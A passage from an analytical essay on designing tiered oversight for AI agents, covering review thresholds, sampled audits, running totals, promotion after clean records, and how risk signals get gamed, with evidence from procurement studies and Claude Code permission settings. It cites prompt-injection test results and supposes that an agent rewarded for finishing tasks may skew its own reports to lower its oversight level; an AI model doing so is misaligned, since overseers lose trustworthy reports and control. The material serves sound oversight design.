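| 60 | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| 64 | 7% | 69% | 18% |
| 68 | 31% | 93% | 82% |
| 72 | 69% | 99% | 99% |

Separate cut-offs protect against an agent at 72 just as well as the margin does, and they needlessly restrict an agent at 60 far less often. They also reduce switching. An agent at 68 changes level after 43% of ratings with one cut-off and after 11% with two. The drawback is that an agent's level depends on its past, so two agents that both score 66 today can have different levels. Separate cut-offs also can't help with a one-time action such as the database deletion, which has no earlier level.

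Yan and colleagues discourage switching in another way, by penalizing each handover between a person and an agent. In their simulations, a higher penalty reduced switching. It also reduced the share of time people had control when the agent started in charge, and increased it when a person did. A company that uses such a penalty should therefore start at the stricter level and exempt urgent takeovers.

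In *SafetyDrift* (2026), the ratings for the data an agent has seen and the most powerful tool it has used can never fall during a run, since an agent that has read a password still has that information later. This is sensible for those two signals, but if they determine the oversight level, long sessions will tend to end under strict oversight.

A margin is less disruptive if the response inside it is mild. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's system for monitoring how far an agent's reasoning has drifted, a person reviews a sample when the score is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, and the agent keeps working. The software takes the agent offline only if the score is higher or the problem persists. They also show that measuring the noise correctly is important, since a threshold based on the wrong sample size flagged about 90% of normal Tier 1 agents instead of the intended 5%.

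For the database deletion, the company can add a margin by using the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval, 10.6%, instead of 2%. If the backup has a 95% chance of working, the expected loss rises from $50 to $265, which is still level 1. The company can therefore accept that level without measuring the error rate more precisely, but it still needs the trial restore.

### Sampled review

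A company could make the chance of review rise gradually with the money a review would save, instead of jumping from no approvals to approval of every action. If a review costs $20, for example, the share of actions reviewed could rise evenly from 0%, where a review would save nothing, to 100%, where it would save $40 or more. Similar actions then have similar chances of review. With a reviewer who stops 13.6% of errors, reviewing the database deletion saves $136 on average without a working backup, so a person always reviews it. After a successful trial restore, the average saving falls to $6.80 and the chance of review to 17%.

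Sampling costs more than a sharp cut-off if the ratings are accurate. The company skips a quarter of the reviews that would each save $30 and carries out a quarter of those that would each save $10. In both cases it loses an average of $2.50 per action, the highest average loss for any action under this scheme. In return, it learns how often supposedly safe actions go wrong. If it reviews 5% of a group, each error it finds represents about 20 in the group.

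Random selection also means that two identical actions can get different treatment. This is easier to justify for an audit of routine changes than for an irreversible payment, so a company should always review actions above some level of possible harm.

### Running totals

A running total addresses small risks that add up. If the company adds the expected losses of the 200 batches, the second batch brings the total to $10 and moves the agent to level 1. After deleting 19,800 records, the agent has to stop and ask for approval, because the hundredth batch would bring the total to $500.

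The total therefore limits the damage, but it triggers approval only after many records have been deleted. The agent could avoid this by first counting the records that match its selection, so the rule can rate the whole task before the first batch. The company must also decide when the total resets. If it resets with every session, the agent can delete 19,800 records today and as many tomorrow. If it never resets, every busy agent eventually needs approval for everything. A monthly total for each database would be a reasonable compromise.

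Du and colleagues tested two kinds of limits on an agent's totals. The first kind comes from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and the software blocks any action that would exceed it. The second kind comes from past runs of similar tasks and covers the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. By default, each of these limits is the 95th percentile of past runs. When an agent reaches one, the software prompts it to reconsider and multiplies the limit by 1.5.

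On AgentDyn, a test with hidden malicious instructions, adding the totals from users' requests reduced successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%, and the agent still completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack. Adding the totals from past runs after a list of allowed tools reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%. But completed tasks fell from 70.0% to 63.3% without an attack and from 63.6% to 57.3% during attacks. The drop without an attack is well within the margin of error. On another test, the totals from past runs did not reduce successful attacks.

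Totals that a user has stated therefore offer a better trade-off. With limits at the 95th percentile, between 5% and 15% of normal runs exceed at least one of the three limits. Loosening a limit after each intervention also weakens the protection, since a limit of 20 calls rises above 100 after four interventions. Du and colleagues suggest that interactive products could ask the user instead.

### More levels

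Adding levels makes the difference in oversight between neighboring levels smaller, but it also adds cut-offs where noise can change an action's level. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the noise has the same standard deviation of 4, about 10% of actions get the wrong level with three cut-offs and about 22% with seven. Most of these actions are only one level off, so the errors matter less if neighboring levels are similar.

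The extra levels also have to differ in practice, which some of Canada's four do not, and reviewers may not be able to apply, say, eight degrees of care. Automatic responses are easier to divide into levels. Once accumulated risk crosses a threshold, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends warning the user and asking what they intend, then requiring extra confirmation, then switching to a more cautious model, and finally ending the session. None of these steps requires a reviewer, but each interrupts some legitimate work.

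### Promotion after a good record

Many companies will want to move an agent to a looser level once it has done well. The difficulty is that a few clean outcomes say little about rare errors. If an agent's error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately 3/n:

| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be up to |
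|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small n, giving 30% for ten trials.

Without a working backup, the database deletion drops from level 2 to level 1 if its chance of error is below 1%. The company would need about 300 error-free deletions to show this, which would take 75 years of quarterly clean-ups. If a backup works 95% of the time, the chance of error only has to be below 20%, and 15 error-free deletions are enough to show that.

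Even these numbers are optimistic if errors cluster, because 50 actions from one session then contain less information than 50 from separate sessions. A moving window also makes the test easier to pass. An agent with a 6% error rate has less than a 5% chance of completing a given set of 50 actions without an error, but over 1,000 actions it has about a 95% chance of completing 50 in a row without an error at some point. The company should therefore decide in advance which actions will count.

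Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action, since hundreds of successful service restarts provide no evidence about changing passwords. One practitioner proposes promoting an agent when people approve about 95% of its actions without changes, but Jarmak points out that no measurements support this proposal. Even if people approved 19 of 20 actions unchanged, the true share needing changes could be as high as 22%.

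The record's total must also include proposals that were rejected or timed out. If a reviewer corrects which customers each database query covers before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the mistake on its own. If reviewers approve more proposals without changes and people later have to reverse more actions, that is a reason not to promote the agent.

A record also applies only to the configuration that produced it, so the level of oversight has to be reconsidered after a new model version or a change to the agent's instructions. Jarmak would keep human approval permanently for irreversible actions with wide effects, because failures may be so rare that no company could collect enough evidence to judge the agent. This takes up reviewers' time even when the agent is reliable, but only a little for a deletion that happens four times a year.

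## Gaming the signals

Every cut-off gives somebody a reason to end up just below it. In the database case, the entry "untested backup" can change to "tested" because someone ran a trial restore, which lowers the risk, or because someone just typed it in, which is gaming because it lowers only the oversight level. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) similarly calls it improvement when people facing automated decisions change a feature that affects the outcome, and manipulation when they change one that doesn't. Gaming can happen without lying. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine parents who learn that a school's admission software uses the number of books at home and buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

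### Who gains from a lower level

| Who | What they gain | Signals they can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who labels a tool | A tool that interrupts its users less and is easier to sell | Labels for severity, reversibility and contact with outsiders |
| The team that fills in an assessment | An earlier launch and fewer reviews to pay for | Potential harm, probability of error, existing safeguards |
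| A user who is tired of prompts | Less waiting | Standing permissions, the wording of a request, the size of each task |
| An outsider who shapes what the agent reads | An action that a reviewer might have refused | Apparent urgency, the apparent identity of a sender or recipient |

An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks also gains from a lower level of oversight, and it may be able to influence any signal that depends on its own reports.

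The people who supply risk signals don't all lose equally when something goes wrong. A developer who labels a deletion tool "not destructive" loses little when a customer's records disappear, so the label deserves less trust than a statement by the database's owner. An assessment team is somewhere in between, because it has to live with the system but can sometimes move it down a level by claiming enough mitigation measures, as in Canada's questionnaire.

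### Permission rules in Claude Code

The clearest field evidence comes from the settings of Claude Code users in June 2026. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, a permission almost as broad. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

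A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A broad rule is technically gaming, because it moves a command from level 2 to level 0 without making it safer. But the product offers these settings openly, and users approve nearly all prompts anyway. A developer who lets the project's test command run without approval is removing an unnecessary prompt. A rule that allows all Python programs, however, also allows one that empties a production database. Developers probably write such broad rules because an agent's commands differ slightly each time, so a narrow rule would prevent few prompts.

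It also matters whose data is at risk. Someone who switches off prompts for a hobby project risks their own work, while an employee who does so on a computer with access to the customer database saves time by putting the company's records at risk. Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases. The behavior they record looks more like a reasonable response to badly placed prompts than widespread bad faith, but either way the company has less oversight than its rule requires.

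### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues' model describes when gaming is worth the effort. A designer publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each case. A person whose case has the features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person makes a change only if some acceptable y costs less than 2. People whom the rule already accepts do nothing.

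For oversight, "accepted" means a lower level, and the gain is avoiding the wait and trouble. The model then predicts that people will move actions from slightly above a cut-off to just below it, and leave those far above it where they are. They will stop just below the cut-off because going further takes more effort and gains nothing. A company should therefore find a cluster of actions just below the cut-off and a gap just above it.

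A designer who expects teams to understate their numbers can make the cut-off stricter. Suppose deletions of 20,000 records or more need approval, and teams report the number themselves and find it worthwhile to understate it by up to 5,000. A team that wants to delete 24,000 records will then report 19,999. If the company lowers the cut-off to 15,000, that team can no longer get below it, but a team with 18,000 records still can. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that this kind of shift is optimal for weighted sums in its model. Only deletions of 20,000 records or more now wait for approval, but this depends on every team with 15,000 to 19,999 records understating its number. An honest team with 18,000 records has to wait for an approval that the company never meant to require.

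A better response may be to make honesty easier. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either manipulate a feature or improve it. If improvement takes little effort, people start to choose it even when they are too far from the threshold for manipulation to be worthwhile. If it takes a lot of effort, everyone who acts at all manipulates. A company could schedule trial restores automatically, so that truthfully reporting a backup as "tested" takes no more effort than doing so falsely.

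Hardt and colleagues can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books, but they show that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary costs, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticizes the standard model for assuming that people know the rule perfectly. Real people can misjudge it and put effort into changes that don't help them.

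### Contracts just below the limit

Public procurement offers a good test of these predictions because many governments impose stricter rules on contracts above a fixed value. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below a threshold, officials could use simplified procedures and informal quotations. Before 2011, contracts clustered just below the $100,000 threshold, and their number dropped sharply above it. After the government raised the threshold to $150,000, the cluster moved there. People like round numbers, so a spike at one proves little, but a spike that moves with the threshold is hard to explain unless officials were responding to it. In the first year after the change, contracts clustered at both values, perhaps because some officials had not noticed the new threshold or had already agreed on terms.

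A Czech reform in July 2006 created new thresholds below which officials could choose which firms to invite, and the officials estimated the contract values themselves. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts clustered just below the new thresholds, mainly in construction and services. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covers more than 45,000 procurements. It estimates that the 750,000-koruna range (about $37,500) just below the construction threshold contained 581 more contracts than a smooth distribution would predict. Firms with untraceable owners were about three times as likely to win contracts just below a threshold, which suggests that some officials were hiding favoritism.

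*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that extra discretion in Hungary raised prices and led officials to choose less productive contractors. Tas (2019) estimated that 10–13% of the EU authorities examined were very likely to be keeping contracts just below thresholds. Contracts below the threshold cost 18–28% more on average when the authority was likely to be doing this.

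But manipulation sometimes improves results. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, studied Italian public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom below the contract value thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000. Ministries and other bodies with appointed heads kept many contracts just under these thresholds, while bodies with elected heads did not. The manipulated projects finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. After a 2006 reform moved the thresholds, manipulation fell and results got worse.

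Carril's findings are consistent with this. When US contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 became eligible for the simplified procedures, their average cost overruns fell by 32% and their delays by 7%. Carril estimates that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000. Cost overruns and delays measure how well suppliers carried out the contracts, which is not quite the same as the quality of what the government bought, although the two were correlated in a sample of IT projects.

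A company that finds a cluster of agent actions just below a cut-off should check how often those actions go wrong. If they do no more harm than similar actions elsewhere, the cut-off is probably too strict. Tightening it also may not improve results. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that later Czech reforms that limited discretion lowered final prices, but not for politically connected firms.

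### How easily each rule gives way

The rules differ in how much someone has to change to obtain a lower level. With an untested backup, the deletion has grade 2 for chance of error, loss and irreversibility. This table shows the smallest change that moves it down one level:

| Rule | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the grades | One grade less on all three signals |
| Sum of the grades | One grade less on any one signal |
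| Expected loss | Any one factor reduced by more than half |
| Majority rule | Either the loss or the irreversibility brought within its limit |
| ISO 13849-1 graph | Avoidance changed from P2 to P1 |

To reduce oversight under a maximum, someone has to lower every signal tied for highest, whereas under a sum they need to lower only the one that is easiest to change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* shows that people facing a weighted sum put all their effort into the one signal that changes the score most per unit of effort. For the deletion, that signal is almost certainly irreversibility, because changing "untested undo" takes a few seconds, while changing the error rate would require altering records of past selections.

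Multiplication is even weaker against a large false claim. If someone enters a 99.5% chance that the backup works, the expected loss falls from 1,000 dollars to 5, and the deletion drops from level 2 to level 0. When the signals are added instead, even the best possible rating for irreversibility lowers the deletion only to level 1.

In the ISO 13849-1 graph, changing the avoidance rating alone lowers the required performance level by one, whatever the other ratings are. Changing severity lowers it by two, but people are less likely to disagree about whether an injury is serious than about whether someone could get out of the way.

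A veto makes one signal decisive, so that signal should be hard to alter. Under the sum with a veto, the irreversible payment of 500,000 dollars goes to level 3 because the possible loss exceeds 100,000 dollars. If it were split into five payments of 100,000 dollars, each would fall to level 1. The maximum would keep all five at level 3 because they are irreversible.

Taking the maximum of the signals protects against gaming less than it seems to. If one signal is higher than the others, lowering that one is enough to lower the maximum. If the same team enters all three signals, having to make three false entries instead of one is hardly a barrier. The number of independent sources someone would have to influence matters more than the number of signals.

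A designer can check any table for weak points by listing the cells where lowering an easily altered signal by one grade also lowers the oversight level. The company can then get that signal from a better source or apply the stricter level to both grades.

### Defenses

Keeping the rule secret is the simplest defense, but it is unreliable. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Anyone who uses an agent every day soon learns which actions trigger a prompt. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) describes a case in Colombia, where a poverty score determined who could receive social benefits. When local officials received the formula, an abrupt jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility limit.

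Designers can give less weight to signals that are easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They paid participants to change how they used their phones, to measure how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing messages, for example, were easier to change than incoming ones. They then offered rewards to people whom an app classified as, say, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, but only by about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each habit was to change. A company could likewise give less weight to a typed claim that a backup was tested than to a log showing that it was restored.

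**Independent sources** are the strongest defense where they exist. The database can count the records that match a selection, and the backup system can supply the date of the last successful restore. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before the upload runs, so the agent's description of the destination matters less. Somebody still decides which destinations count as trusted, so that list needs protection too. Other signals, such as the likely loss, require judgment, so it matters who chooses and pays the person making it.

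Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Repeat measurements indicated that 29% of the audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, many only just below it. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

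False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The researchers introduced all the measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a project team choose who checks its risk ratings.

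**Random audits** can also deter gaming on their own if being caught has consequences. A false entry is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. If an entry saves a user 20 dollars' worth of waiting and the company checks 20% of entries, the penalty has to be worth more than 100 dollars to the user. Losing the right to certify backups for a few months might be enough. For backups, the audit is a trial restore, so it also reduces uncertainty about the risk. The company can't penalize an anonymous outsider, so audits can reveal an outsider's manipulation but can't deter it.

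**Settings that users can only tighten**, like those in KYA, prevent a tired user or a hurried team from loosening the rule. Claude Code's auto mode similarly ignores permission rules that would let any command run, but those permissions take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Neither approach stops people from falsifying the rule's inputs. Such settings work best if people have little reason to leave them. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. This is a customer story from the seller, but it fits the pattern in the settings data.

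**Totals over linked actions** work against splitting, but splitting is only one way to get below a limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a Colombian official who needs to buy something worth $7,250 when the limit is $7,112. The official can shift the contract below the limit by estimating its value at $6,900, or split it into two contracts of $4,000.

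They examined about 120,000 contracts from 2018 to March 2024 and compared buyers with similar budgets but different limits. The excess of contracts just below the lower limit was 60% of the comparison group's total, and the shortfall just above it was 57%. Splitting contracts would have increased their number, so the similar figures suggest that most officials lowered contract values instead. The evidence at the higher limit was less clear. Carril also found little sign of splitting, which US rules forbid. The cluster below the US threshold looked almost the same among offices that had only one contract with a given firm that year.

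Totals also depend on recognizing which actions belong together. Ivars and Olave Cruz counted contracts as split if the same buyer issued them within seven days and their type, duration and value were similar. They acknowledge that a careful official could avoid detection by varying the values or dates. For the customer database, linking deletions by database and selection rule would be safer than linking them by date or session. Using the database's own count would also be safer than adding up self-reported numbers, because a team could report 19,999 records and delete 24,000.
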